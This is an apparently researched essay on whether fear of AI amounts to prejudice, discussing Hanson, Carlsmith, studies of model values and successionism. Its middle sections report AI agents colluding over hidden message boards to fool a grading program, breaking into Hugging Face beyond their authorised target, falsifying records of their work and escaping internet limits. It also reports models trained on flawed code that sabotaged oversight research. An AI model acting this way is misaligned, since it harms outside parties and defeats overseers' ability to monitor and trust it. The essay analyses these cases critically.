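At the ordinary pace of value change, a woman who lives to 80 sees about 3 per cent of the values she was born into disappear. At the faster pace, she sees 96 per cent disappear and spends most of her life among people who share little of what she cares about.

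The pace of change also affects who can object. At the ordinary pace, parents have 25 years to argue with their children before the next 1 per cent is lost, and the children have time to change their minds. At the faster pace, 1 per cent is lost every three months, which is less time than many parliaments need to pass an important law.

But both columns of years end with the same share of our values left. Hanson told Aaronson that some people say they care only about where change ends up. If Aaronson cares about the rate, Hanson suggested, perhaps he objects to fast change in general, with or without AI. On this calculation, that is a fair reply. The end point would change if something held part of our values in place. For example, if biology permanently protected half of them, the share left would never fall below 50 per cent at either speed.

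Speed could also affect where values end up. Suppose each generation also recovers 2 per cent of what earlier generations lost, by reading old books or reviving old customs. At the ordinary pace, losses and recoveries balance when about two-thirds of the original values remain. If losses speed up a hundredfold and recoveries don't, they balance when about 2 per cent remain. So Aaronson's worry about losing influence gives him a reason to care about speed even if he cares only about where values end up. The same reasoning would apply to human culture if it changed that fast.

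Aaronson added that people care about continuity. He has little in common with his two-year-old self, but he identifies with that child through all the selves in between. Hanson replied that AI will also change continuously, with each version only slightly different from the last. Aaronson thought that an AI improving itself might break that continuity. Hanson suspected that the break people really care about is the one between human minds and other minds.

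Small steps are a poor guarantee, though, because they can lead anywhere. A man can slide a little further into addiction each week without ever changing suddenly. Similarly, each generation might approve of the next, while the first would be appalled by the hundredth, with which it would share only 37 per cent of its values.

The calculation also gives every value equal weight. If some matter far more than others, as Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile*, a single early loss could do more damage than dozens of later ones.

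### A strange future and a worthless one

Aaronson pointed out that Yudkowsky's followers fear something trivial, such as a machine that rearranges matter into tiny squiggles, rather than something merely different from humanity. He had trouble imagining anything clever enough to take over the world yet so uninteresting, though he allowed that this might be a failure of his imagination. He tells academic colleagues who dismiss the scenario as science fiction that no deep principle rules it out, and he tells people who consider it inevitable that none guarantees it.

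Grace's ledger world was worthless because nobody in it enjoyed anything. Hanson asked whether she would be horrified to learn that a wish for status explained most of her own behaviour. She answered that a person who has experiences and enjoys them is different from a process that only increases a number, even if the two behave alike.

Hanson thought it would cost little to ensure that AI systems have experiences, because companies will supply such systems if customers want them. He guessed that people would pay at least 5 per cent more for a cook or chauffeur with an inner life. Grace suspected that people might prefer one without, though she was less sure about colleagues. Even if Hanson is right about what customers want, they can't check whether a machine has experiences, so one that only seems to enjoy their company would sell just as well as one that does. Hanson replied that the easiest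 way to make a machine seem conscious might be to make it conscious, but actors can portray grief convincingly without feeling it.

One reader of Hanson's synthesis thought the two sides were picturing different futures. Hanson imagines AI systems with beliefs, attitudes and values, so he asks why ours should count for more. The reader thought many of Hanson's opponents imagine a mindless process with no values, such as automated factories that keep building self-driving cars after all the people have gone. Because that future has no inhabitants, objecting to it isn't intolerance.

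Hanson considers such futures implausible. He called the paperclip machine a cartoonish extreme and said he couldn't think of an evolutionary setting that would favour it. When Mowshowitz asked how bad things would have to be before he wished nobody had built AI, Hanson found the question hard. He said he would wish that if he would have preferred humanity to live some number of years longer and then die out. He also admitted that a vast uniformity would disappoint him, because the universe already looks like that and he hopes for something better.

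This concession is important because it means Hanson also thinks a future could fail, though he and Mowshowitz disagree about how likely that is. Hanson argued that someone who knew only about sunlight and nutrients might have predicted a single best organism for using them, but the Earth has hundreds of thousands of plant species. He added that evolution often has several stable outcomes, so the effects of historical accidents, such as where cities stand, can last for a very long time. Mowshowitz replied that variety falls sharply wherever people apply a lot of pressure to get what they want. A wheat field is an example, and an AI with a single aim and the power to pursue it might treat the whole world as farmers treat a field.

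### Killing people and changing what their successors value

People who fear AI often fear both mass killing and a future without value, but either could happen without the other. An AI that killed everyone and then built a civilisation full of music and friendship would have committed mass murder, but the future it created would still have some value. Human descendants who slowly stopped caring about anything we care about could produce a worthless future without hurting anybody.

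Hanson's argument about changing values applies mainly to the second fear. Aaronson similarly distinguished wanting your group to dominate from wanting it to survive. He thought many more people, including moral philosophers, would accept partiality toward your group's survival.

Lantz thinks people who fear AI could tell Hanson that they are worried about catastrophes rather than value drift, because a civilisation can get permanently stuck in certain states. He calls these "rocks in front of our canoe, not distant shores". He adds that Hanson also fears such a trap, a world government that stops all change and keeps humanity on Earth.

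Hanson can answer that human descendants might kill us too, and in his synthesis he adds that they might first mislead us about their intentions. He told Aaronson that people worry too much about shared values and too little about law, as he had argued in 2009. He thinks people ask about an AI system's values mainly to find out whether it will wipe them out.

Aaronson thought this might be their clearest disagreement. He imagined a Jewish person in the 1930s considering a move back to Europe. A country's laws might have looked acceptable, but she would have been wise to look at its culture too, because law and culture change together. Hanson replied that large companies and government agencies behave tolerably because law and competition force them to. Aaronson answered that they consist of people, whom we can blame as individuals. Hanson said the law makes this possible and could hold an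 AI system in the same position accountable.

Hanson is right that the people inside an organisation are often a weak safeguard, since companies have seldom struggled to find staff willing to carry out profitable wrongdoing. But a law works only if its target wants to avoid the penalty and somebody is strong enough to impose it. Fines and prison work on executives because they meet both conditions. Hanson said that there are many ways to hold AI systems accountable and that we just haven't chosen among them, but Aaronson wasn't convinced.

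### Carlsmith's version of the charge

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out Hanson's charge more formally in *Does AI Risk "Other" the AIs?* (2024). His reconstruction has three steps:

1. People who worry about AI fear future AI systems more than future humans. They think AI systems are more likely to kill everyone, overthrow governments and seize property, and more likely to have values that would leave the future almost worthless.
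2. Neither of these beliefs is true.
3. The extra fear is therefore best explained as arbitrary favouritism towards one's own group.

Carlsmith first points out that Yudkowsky and others like him are generally willing to care about an AI system that can feel, even if it is made of silicon. He adds that some differences justify fear. If Bob enjoys murder and you don't, you may try to keep him away from your children and out of power. People who oppose racism and sexism usually appeal to something that everyone shares, such as being a person or being able to suffer, but any such standard still excludes some things, such as the apples we eat and the laptops we own.

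Most of the disagreement is about the second step, and Carlsmith doubts both halves of Hanson's case for it. Hanson argues that AI systems will be more like us than people fear, because companies will train them to fit into the human economy. Carlsmith thinks it is too quick to conclude from this training that the systems will have values like ours. He also thinks Hanson takes for granted that laws will keep protecting people after AI systems hold most of the physical power.

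The other half is the claim that future humans will be less like us than people expect. Carlsmith is more sympathetic to this, but he suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified the ancient Greeks or hunter-gatherers would be by our values after full reflection, even if we ignore our wealth. He also suggests that he and Hanson might disagree about how much human values would change in a future without AI.

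As evidence for the third step, Hanson observes in his synthesis that people who favour humans over AI also tend to expect human values to change slowly and AI systems to be selfish, deceptive and good at plotting together. He writes that these correlations would be "puzzling and hard to explain" if partiality didn't drive the opinions.

It isn't very puzzling that these beliefs about AI occur together. A doctor who thinks a lump is cancer will also expect it to grow, spread and come back after treatment, because each of those beliefs makes the others more likely. She doesn't need to be prejudiced to hold them all. Similarly, someone who has concluded that AI systems will have alien aims has a reason to expect deception too. Hanson grants that perceived differences may lead to partiality as well as result from it, so the correlation alone can't show which came first.

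### What the Greeks would have wanted

Hanson often points out that we are glad our ancestors didn't control our values. Carlsmith thinks this is a bad test, because almost anyone is glad nobody replaced them with someone who had different values. If we carelessly created beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they too would be glad we hadn't interfered.

He proposes asking whether the Greeks themselves would be glad, on reflection, that they hadn't made us more like them. According to one traditional view, they would, because if we could explain to Aristotle, who defended slavery, why it is wrong, he would come to agree. He would then see that stopping later generations from abolishing it would have been a mistake by his own standards.

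But Hanson can't easily use this answer. He thinks reason had little to do with how values changed in the past, and he expects the same in future. If so, Aristotle might understand us perfectly and still be horrified. Hanson seems to want us to follow the Greeks' example and let the future go its own way. Carlsmith asks why we should want to do that if, on Hanson's account, the Greeks got a future they would have hated even after full reflection.

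Hanson could reply that the Greeks had no real choice, so their case can't teach us what to choose. That may be true, but then history is also much less reassuring, because we would know only that people with no control over the future had descendants who are glad to exist.

### A reason for more control

Carlsmith then supposes that Hanson is right about the facts, and even that human values, without any AI, would drift until our descendants' world was as worthless to us as a world of paperclips. Someone who wants the future to contain things of value would then have a reason to control it more. It would be odd for them to worry less about AI because they had learned of a second danger.

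Carlsmith would leave room for changes in values that we would endorse on reflection, so control needn't mean fixing today's opinions for ever. He also rejects Hanson's comparison of control to brainwashing. He imagines a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only paperclips. If you push the boulder towards another button, which creates Bill, who believes in moral duties, you haven't brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. But Carlsmith admits that training a present-day AI system is less like choosing which mind to create and raises more serious worries about brainwashing.

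He also admits that the idea of controlling later people's values makes him uncomfortable, however strong the argument for it. He wonders what gives anyone the right to steer those values, and he thinks Hanson is right to connect this discomfort with attempts to control the values of AI systems. He wants people who work on alignment to take the discomfort seriously, but he doesn't claim to have resolved it.

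The discomfort has some historical basis. Canadian and Australian officials took many thousands of Indigenous children from their families to raise them with the government's preferred values, and many of those officials believed they were improving the children's future. Carlsmith's boulder is a gentler case because nobody exists yet to be harmed. But people's values change after birth, so anyone who wanted to prevent drift for centuries would have to keep influencing living people, some of whom would resist.

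Hanson's best answer draws on this problem. He told Grace that reducing the risk of drift seemed neither feasible nor fair, since we choose what we become and our descendants should be able to do the same. He asked what would have happened if people in 1960 had decided what all future computers could be like. He said twenty years of thinking first wouldn't have helped them much, because people learn about many things only by doing them. Grace replied that the people of 1960 did build the computers they wanted. Hanson said they hadn't tried to constrain all later ones.

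He told Mowshowitz that a creature whose values could never change would probably be poor and limited. He also repeated his warning about global government. Mowshowitz broadly agreed about the danger but would accept it to prevent an AI that destroys everything good.

The choice between controlling the future and leaving it alone depends on two probabilities. Let *d* be the chance that an unguided future ends up worthless, and *k* the chance that a controlled one does, perhaps because a tyrant takes over the controls. If the two futures are otherwise equally good, control is the better choice when *k* is smaller than *d*. If *k* is 30 per cent, for example, control is the worse choice when *d* is 10 per cent and the better one when *d* is 90 per cent. In Carlsmith's hypothetical, *d* is 100 per cent, so almost any attempt at control is worth making.

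Hanson can therefore reject the hypothetical and say that drift leads to strange but worthwhile places. He seems to believe this, given his confidence that love, law and old arguments will survive in some form. But the more drift he predicts for our descendants from the history of human values, in order to show that AI is no worse, the higher he pushes *d* and the weaker his case becomes for leaving either of them alone. To stay calm about both, he needs evidence that AI systems will keep enough of what we value. His main reason for expecting this is that companies will build early AI systems "to fit in human slots and feel comfortable to humans".

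## Whether AI systems take on human values and keep rules: the evidence to 2026

Hanson's belief that companies will build AI systems to suit human jobs is a prediction, so events can test it. His 2023 essays for Quillette contain several such claims, and the charge of prejudice depends on four of them:

1. Developers will make AI systems that think and act roughly as humans do, and will pass much of human culture on to them.
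2. The companies that supply these systems will monitor and test them in great detail, because that is cheap and the companies are liable for damage.
3. When a system misbehaves, its makers and their customers will bear most of the cost.
4. AI systems are "at least decades" from being able to replace people in most of today's job tasks.

If these claims are right, people who still fear AI are ignoring good evidence, which is a sign of prejudice. But if any of them is wrong, the fear has some support that doesn't depend on AI being strange.

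The claim about jobs is the hardest to judge so soon, because decades from 2023 means 2043 at the earliest. Nobody has yet shown an AI system that can do most job tasks, but some systems can already do days of skilled work in particular trades, as the computer break-ins described below show. When readers commenting on a 2026 post by Hanson asked whether he now expected human-level AI sooner, he replied, "I said nothing about timescales here."

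### Values in what AI systems say

There is good evidence that AI systems have picked up human ways of talking about values. For *Values in the Wild* (2025), Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, took 700,000 anonymised real conversations from one week and kept the 308,210 in which Claude had to make a judgement. A language model identified 3,307 values in Claude's answers, of which helpfulness and professionalism were the most common. Claude strongly supported the user's values in about 28 per cent of these conversations and strongly resisted them in about 3 per cent, usually when the user wanted something harmful.

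Hanson could fairly point out that almost everything on the list is familiar. But the study measured what the systems say, which doesn't show how they will act, just as a manager can't tell from a shop assistant's politeness to customers whether she would return a lost wallet. Companies also train these systems to be pleasant and useful, so it isn't surprising that they sound like good employees.

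In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues tried to find out what trade-offs models would make by asking them to choose between many pairs of outcomes. They then worked out which scale of values best explained the choices. Larger models chose more consistently. *Governments must stop AI Bias*, an angry blog post about the results, illustrates the method with a choice between saving a sick child born in New York and one born in Tokyo. According to the post, the choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that an American life was worth less than a tenth of a Nigerian or Chinese one. If asked directly, the model may deny preferring any country's people.

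The blogger blames left-wing universities for this pattern, but it could also come from later training or from the wording of the questions. A model's statements about equality can contradict its choices. People are inconsistent in this way too, though it is odd that a model built by an American company ranks Americans so low. Forced choices are better evidence than polite conversation because the model has to sacrifice one thing for another. But the choices are hypothetical, so they don't show what the model would do when a choice had consequences.

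A third study suggests that these values can be unstable. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples of an assistant providing code with security flaws without warning the user. They then tested the model on questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, about a fifth of its answers were disturbing, and in some it said that AI should enslave humans. The original model almost never gave such answers.

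People who are dishonest about one thing usually seem to stay decent about others, but this model, after training on flawed code, also began praising dictators. The researchers then trained a model on the same code but changed the requests so that users asked for it to teach a security class. That model stayed much as it was before, so the harm came mainly from the assistant deceiving someone in the examples, not from the code itself. This gives some support to Hanson's view that we should think about AI systems as we think about children, who learn from what a lesson implies about them as well as from the lesson itself.

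Anthropic researchers found something similar in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025). A model that learned to cheat on programming tests also misbehaved in other ways. When they asked it to help with research on detecting such cheating, it sabotaged the work about 12 per cent of the time. When they told it during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

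### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts more than two million AI models. An agent is an AI system that works through a task by itself over many steps. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment for the work. They agreed with OpenAI on which questions to answer, but OpenAI chose the range of dates and could remove confidential details from what they published.

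OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents a series of hacking exercises and meant each agent to work alone. Some exercises were accidentally impossible. Agents that got stuck found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Most of these were about how to fool the program that would mark their work. About 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face, mainly because they hoped to find out how the marking was done.

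They didn't need to. Within hours of making contact they had worked out answers that would have passed, but they thought the marking program would check how they had got them. OpenAI had never set up such a check. (Words like "hoped" and "thought" describe what the agents wrote while they worked and what they then did. Whether they felt anything is a separate matter.)

The investigators looked at the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

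| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the marking program or reach it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To gain shared equipment or access | 66 |
| To see what was there | 44 |
| Another agent had given it the job | 25 |
| To restart the program it had to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

AI systems did this sorting, and the investigators had no time to check it carefully. But none of the reasons is a wish to hurt anybody, so this case doesn't contradict Hanson's 2023 claim that nobody had seen an AI system develop substantially hostile intentions. That claim offers limited reassurance, because the harm people fear doesn't depend on hostility.

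The agents also knew they were breaking the rules. In the records that Wijk and colleagues read, one agent noted that "the user only authorizes target server", which did not include Hugging Face. Some agents expressed ethical doubts, but these very rarely changed what they did. At least one refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Reports from shortly before these records were read had suggested that the agents didn't know they were breaking rules. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that the models may not even have considered their work cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent he had studied "wasn't trying to break things". The economist Kenneth Rogoff argued in *The Canary in the AI Coal Mine* that it wasn't cheating from the models' point of view, since they had broken no explicit rule.

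So these agents could state the rule, explain why it mattered and still break it. Studies of conversation can't measure this gap between what agents say and what they do. If someone had surveyed the agents' values on the morning of the attack, honesty and respect for property might have ranked near the top.

### How human the misconduct was

Much of the agents' behaviour resembled that of human colleagues. They apologised for false alarms and held one another to promises. One worried that it would be unfair to keep a discovery from agents with deadlines of their own. Others gave up their own chance of passing so that the group could learn something, sometimes after heavy pressure. One reluctant agent noted that its "gut" was against doing this, then decided that fairness required it. The investigators saw little sign of free-riding.

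These details support Hanson's prediction that AI systems will be roughly human in outlook more strongly than any list of values from polite conversations could. They also weaken his reason for finding that prediction comforting. The agents had learned to be loyal, to be fair and to keep their word, but they applied these virtues to one another and to the job of cheating, with no benefit to Hugging Face. A slave raider who shares his captives fairly among his brothers likewise overlooks the wrong done to the captives.

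Hanson can reply that people also break rules when they think they can get away with it. In 2011, Georgia state investigators named 178 teachers and principals in Atlanta who took part in cheating on their pupils' tests. The teachers were under pressure to meet targets that many thought impossible, and their colleagues were cheating too. In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times, 2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu quotes one of OpenAI's agents giving almost the same excuse: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

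Prosecutors charged 35 people in the Atlanta case, and several went to prison, but nobody concluded that teachers are fundamentally unlike other people. Similarly, if 700 employees of one company had broken into another, calling for closer supervision of them would not have been prejudice. The double-standard test therefore permits a strong reaction to the agents, provided that we would react the same way to people who did the same thing.

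The attack also spread much faster than the cheating in Atlanta, which took years, slow enough for a head teacher to act days after hearing a rumour. On 11 July, the share of agents on the message board taking part in the attack rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent within hours of a first success.

### Whether OpenAI was watching

Hanson expected companies to watch their systems closely, and thought owners who did so were unlikely to miss a radical change in a profitable system's behavior. OpenAI had several chances to notice. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the first unexpected communication between agents to May.

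| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Agents communicate with one another in ways OpenAI did not expect |
| 26 June | An agent gains full control of an internal system |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity causes an outage; OpenAI starts a security investigation and pauses some tests |
| 7 July | OpenAI approves a restart |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 11 July | Hundreds of agents join the attack on Hugging Face |
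| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts them out |
| 16 July | Hugging Face makes the attack public without knowing who was behind it |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). This is only partial evidence against the claim about monitoring, since OpenAI did notice the outage and stop to investigate. It restarted when it thought it had fixed the problem, but a day later there was a new message board on its systems.

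Hanson also said that monitoring is cheap. The investigators used about $400,000 of computing credit from OpenAI to study some 1,300 records of agents at work and the accompanying messages, or roughly $300 a record. Studying 20,000 agents in the same depth would cost about $6 million, and the investigators say the AI systems that did most of the reading were often unreliable. An automatic alarm costs far less than an investigation, but it only detects what its designers thought of, and nobody at OpenAI had planned for agents that wrote to each other.

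### Who paid

This case is evidence against the claim that makers and customers would bear most of the losses. Hugging Face was neither the maker nor the customer in OpenAI's tests, yet it had to find the intruders, shut them out and report them to the police, all before OpenAI had said anything in public. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive as seeing "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, but that doesn't reduce Hugging Face's losses. Axios reports that the agents also reached systems belonging to other outsiders. OpenAI suffered too, mostly in reputation, and nobody has published a full account of either side's losses.

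How losses are divided affects how careful a company has reason to be. Suppose there is an even chance of a break-in that would cost the maker $2 million and outsiders $8 million, and a $3 million safeguard would prevent it. The maker's own expected loss is $1 million, so the safeguard isn't worth buying. If the maker had to pay for everyone's losses, its expected loss would be $5 million and it would buy the safeguard.

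Hanson had allowed for this in the April essay. He wrote that if failures might hurt outsiders more than the companies responsible, the law should extend liability to those cases and perhaps require insurance. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, a long essay published after the attack, also calls for companies to be liable for what their agents do. So people could support the same law whether or not they believe the catastrophe stories.

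### Whether AI systems act together

Barnett had argued that AI systems would be as divided as people are, and that recruits would make plots hard to keep secret. The attack is the best evidence so far on the first point, but the share of agents that joined the attack depends on which agents we count. Seven hundred of the 1,200 joined, or 58 per cent, but many of the 1,200 had stopped running or had not yet arrived when it began. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90 per cent joined. The attackers were at most about 3.5 per cent of all the agents OpenAI had launched, which numbered at least in the tens of thousands. Most of the others never joined the message board, so we can't tell how many would have refused.

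Nobody told the agents to cooperate, and OpenAI had tried to keep them apart. This makes it hard to maintain that AI systems won't act together unless somebody organises them. But the agents had much more in common than Barnett's imagined AI systems. They worked for one company and were trying to pass the same kind of test. They were also mostly copies of one unreleased model. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimates that the other main model accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity. A fairer trial of Barnett's view would set agents from rival companies against each other and reward some of them for catching the rest.

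Barnett had criticised a story about "Alex" by Cotra, one of the investigators, for treating many copies of a model as a single character. Her team's findings don't quite match either her picture or Barnett's. The agents gave themselves names, specialised, disagreed and sometimes got in each other's way. One of them handed out about a tenth of all the assignments. The agents never found the general method they were looking for to fool the marking program, yet at the height of the attack nearly all of them were doing the same thing.

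### How much one incident proves

Rogoff reports a natural objection that the attack shows little, because OpenAI had switched off many of the models' usual safeguards to test how well they could hack, and the agents did no serious harm. He attributes the episode to human error, which he finds frightening in itself. An agent told to break into one computer may also be more willing to break into a second computer than an agent told to book a hotel. OpenAI asked the outside investigators to consider whether the exercise had contributed to the misconduct.

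The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests it had set up wrongly (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). These incidents make it harder to blame one bad model or one careless company, but they come largely from tests, where systems are under more pressure than usual and people are looking for misbehaviour.

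Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report published with the model in September 2026, rates the risk from misalignment as "low". A company's judgement of its own product needs outside confirmation, but this one may well be right about any single task. But a system that seriously exceeded its instructions only once in a million tasks would still do so ten times a day if it did ten million tasks a day. Whether that was tolerable would depend on what the system had access to each time.

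Other writers think the whole discussion gives the agents too much credit. In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two long-standing defenders of new technology, who say they have no special knowledge of AI, see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. They may be right, but volition matters more for blame than for danger. The two writers largely accept this, since they add that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

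People in computer security mostly saw the attack as a failure to take basic precautions, while people in AI safety saw it as a failure of alignment. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* argues that both are partly right. It says that known methods of control would have prevented the attack, but that companies must invest in these methods for them to keep up with more capable agents. This moderate position doesn't depend on any view about whether machines are alien.

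The worst scenarios of people who fear AI involve systems that hide their aims from the people in charge. These agents put a lot of effort into tampering with the records of their own work, and about 7 per cent of the records contained some false entries, all small tests as far as the investigators could see. But the agents were trying to deceive a marking program. Greenblatt says they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans", and they wrote their plans in reasoning that people could read afterwards. Better fakes would have been harder to find, but if careful concealment from humans would have counted as confirmation of these fears, then these findings are some evidence against them.

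### Conduct or difference

People calling for slower AI development in autumn 2026 mostly cited what the systems had done. If their fear were prejudice against strangers, they should have mainly cited how strange the systems were. Acemoglu describes in The Korea Times how the heads of several AI companies joined calls to "pace" development after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked outside systems. They said they worried that systems might become very powerful while acting against people's goals, ethics or the law. OpenAI also stopped some of its tests in July because agents had taken over an internal system. In September it paused training of its most capable models after an agent got round limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India.

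These executives could have other motives. The Breakthrough Journal writers mention a suspicion that companies want an excuse to spend less on a race none of them can win. That would be a reason to distrust the executives, but it has nothing to do with othering.

Acemoglu accepts that the conduct was bad but, unlike many people, sees no compelling evidence that well-trained and well-monitored models will escape human control. He thinks models learn to cheat, flatter and bluff because companies train them to score highly on narrow measures, such as users' approval or the number of finished tasks. He wants companies to build systems for particular uses instead. He also asks whose objectives a system should match, because the people who run AI companies don't want the same things as most workers. His diagnosis fits the agents' conduct, which was aimed at a mark much more than at the skill the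 mark was supposed to measure.

Some people do object to difference itself, or at least take sides openly. One reader of Hanson's blog wrote in September that he simply wants humanity to survive, and that anyone who refuses to treat AI systems as outsiders would have to see no real loss in human extinction. The second claim is wrong, because the death of eight billion people would be a terrible loss even to someone with no loyalty to the species. But Hanson is right that some people argue this way, and their argument doesn't depend on break-ins, since this reader would presumably feel the same about machines that had never broken a rule.

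### Hanson's answer

Hanson's post *Beware Othering AIs*, which this reader was answering, appeared a month after the investigators' report but doesn't discuss the attack. Hanson says many people treat AI systems as barbarians by nature, who would kill us unless we enslaved them completely. He compares this with the claim that American slaves would kill everyone if freed, one of the main arguments against freeing them. He also warns that people treated enough like barbarians may start to behave that way, "at least for a time".

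The comparison with slavery is a good test of how people handle evidence. Defenders of slavery kept predicting massacres even though they could see that free Black families lived peacefully in their own towns and, after 1838, that freed people in the British Caribbean had not massacred anyone. Someone who fears AI because AI agents broke into a company's computers is responding to something that happened. That person would be more like the defenders of slavery if such incidents stopped for years, even under rigorous testing, and his opinion didn't change.

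The warning about barbarians has less support. As far as their reasoning shows, OpenAI's agents were trying to get a pass mark rather than resist captivity. But the experiments by Betley and by MacDiarmid suggest that a system can learn a general lesson about its own character from how people present its work, so Hanson may be right that it matters what we teach these systems about themselves.

He also compares AI systems to children and concedes that "maybe they need discipline now", though they can eventually be free. Many people who want strict control of AI would agree to discipline now but disagree with him about when it should end and who should decide. In another 2026 post, Hanson wrote that descendants might kill their ancestors but that this is "hardly something to expect". When a reader objected that evolution is full of such cases, the reply was that to expect something is to think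 it more likely than not. By that definition, someone who sees a one-in-six chance of descendants killing their ancestors doesn't expect it.

Another reader of that post asked what kind of evidence, gathered before a system is released, could persuade Hanson that AI is unusually dangerous. The question is fair, and Hanson's opponents should likewise say what evidence would persuade them that a system had matured. With children we rely on age, because we have watched billions of them mature on much the same timetable, and we have the advantage of being bigger than they are for the first dozen years. A reader of *Beware Othering AIs* objected that children can't become unimaginably smarter than their parents. If an AI system can, it may become powerful before it develops good judgement, and people will have to decide how much freedom to give it when it is already able to take that freedom for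 itself.

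## Successionism: from accepting AI descendants to welcoming replacement

Hanson thinks AI systems may need discipline now but should eventually be free. Some people go further and say they would be content, or even pleased, if AI systems replaced humanity. Several of them also use the charge of prejudice as part of their case for replacement.

AI systems might take humanity's place by making the decisions that shape the future while people live on, or people might disappear altogether. The term "successionism" covers both outcomes, though someone can welcome the loss of human control and still dread extinction.

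### Tolerating replacement and wishing for it

People who accept replacement do so on very different terms.

| Attitude | Why replacement is acceptable | What would count against it | Closest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerant | It happens gradually and within the law | Killing and theft | Hanson |
| Conditional | The successor has certain good qualities | A successor that lacks them | Daniel Faggella |
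| Unconditional | It continues a process that is good in itself | Very little | Some "effective accelerationists" |

Hanson counts as tolerant because he accepts a world dominated by digital minds but relies on law and property to protect the humans who remain. His argument does not depend on human extinction being good.

The computer scientist Richard Sutton is harder to classify. He helped to found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as saying that succession to AI is inevitable, that the machines may "displace us from existence", and that we should not resist. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons: nobody can decide for humanity as a whole, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level,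 and the most intelligent agents will gain resources and power over time.

The last step is doubtful, since among people the cleverest seldom end up in charge. Even if all four steps are true, it follows only that succession will happen, not that it would be good. Death is inevitable too, and doctors still treat the sick. Besides, advice not to resist is useful only if resistance could change something, in which case succession isn't quite inevitable.

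Sutton also compares AI systems to children, whom we guide and teach but don't treat as machines to control. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit quotes this remark in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025). Most parents would agree with this view of raising children. They expect their children to become independent and outlive them, but few would accept their children pushing them out of existence.

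Faggella, an AI market researcher who hosts The Trajectory, asks which successor would deserve the future. Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a talk in which Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that now carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further than we can, he asked, shouldn't we let it?

Faggella sets two main conditions for a "worthy successor". It must be conscious, and it must keep developing new powers and new kinds of experience, which he calls autopoiesis. He uses "potentia" for the whole range of powers by which living things keep themselves going, and he wants that range to grow. He therefore has his own reason to fear AI, since companies might build a powerful machine that feels nothing or stops developing. Neither condition requires the successor to be kind, so an AI that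 conquered humanity could meet both.

Effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", is a movement begun in 2022 to advance technology as fast as possible. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who writes online as Beff Jezos, argues from thermodynamics that matter tends to arrange itself to capture energy and use it to preserve and copy itself. He says the universe strongly favours futures with more of this, and that e/acc aims to speed the process up. He also writes that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that it doesn't matter whether future intelligence is biological.

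Verdon comes closest to wanting replacement for its own sake, but physics can't show that replacement is desirable. People can also resist physical tendencies, as they do when they build dams to hold back water. Not everyone linked with e/acc shares his indifference. The investor Marc Andreessen named e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", yet he insists in his manifesto that people have always been, and always will be, the masters of technology.

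Ginevra Davis's essay *The Silicon Man* (Arena Magazine, March 2026) suggests that humanity's purpose might be to create its successors. "Man evolved to mine the silicon," she writes. Even if evolution did lead to silicon chips, that wouldn't give anyone a duty to make them or to step aside afterwards, just as a man whose parents had him so that somebody would inherit their shop is free to choose another career.

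### The step from the charge to the conclusion

Suppose a village council refuses to sell its playing field because the buyer is foreign. A councillor shows everyone that this is bigotry. That removes a bad reason for refusing, but it doesn't give the council a reason to sell, and the children still need somewhere to play.

If the charge of prejudice succeeds, it removes the objection that AI systems are different from us. Four other objections remain: billions of people might die, nobody knows whether machines can feel, a mistake might be permanent, and living people don't want to be replaced. Someone could give a conscious machine the same moral weight as a person and still hold all four.

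The principle behind the charge also supports sharing the world. Campaigners against racial discrimination wanted employers and schools to admit the people they had shut out, and didn't ask existing staff and pupils to leave. If 80 billion AI systems had lives as good as ours, they and eight billion humans would have 88 billion good lives between them. Removing the humans would reduce that total to 80 billion. Replacement would be better only if the humans used resources that could support more or better lives in machines. Shiller argued for replacement in 2017, but he needed extra premises about resource use and wellbeing that the charge of prejudice doesn't provide.

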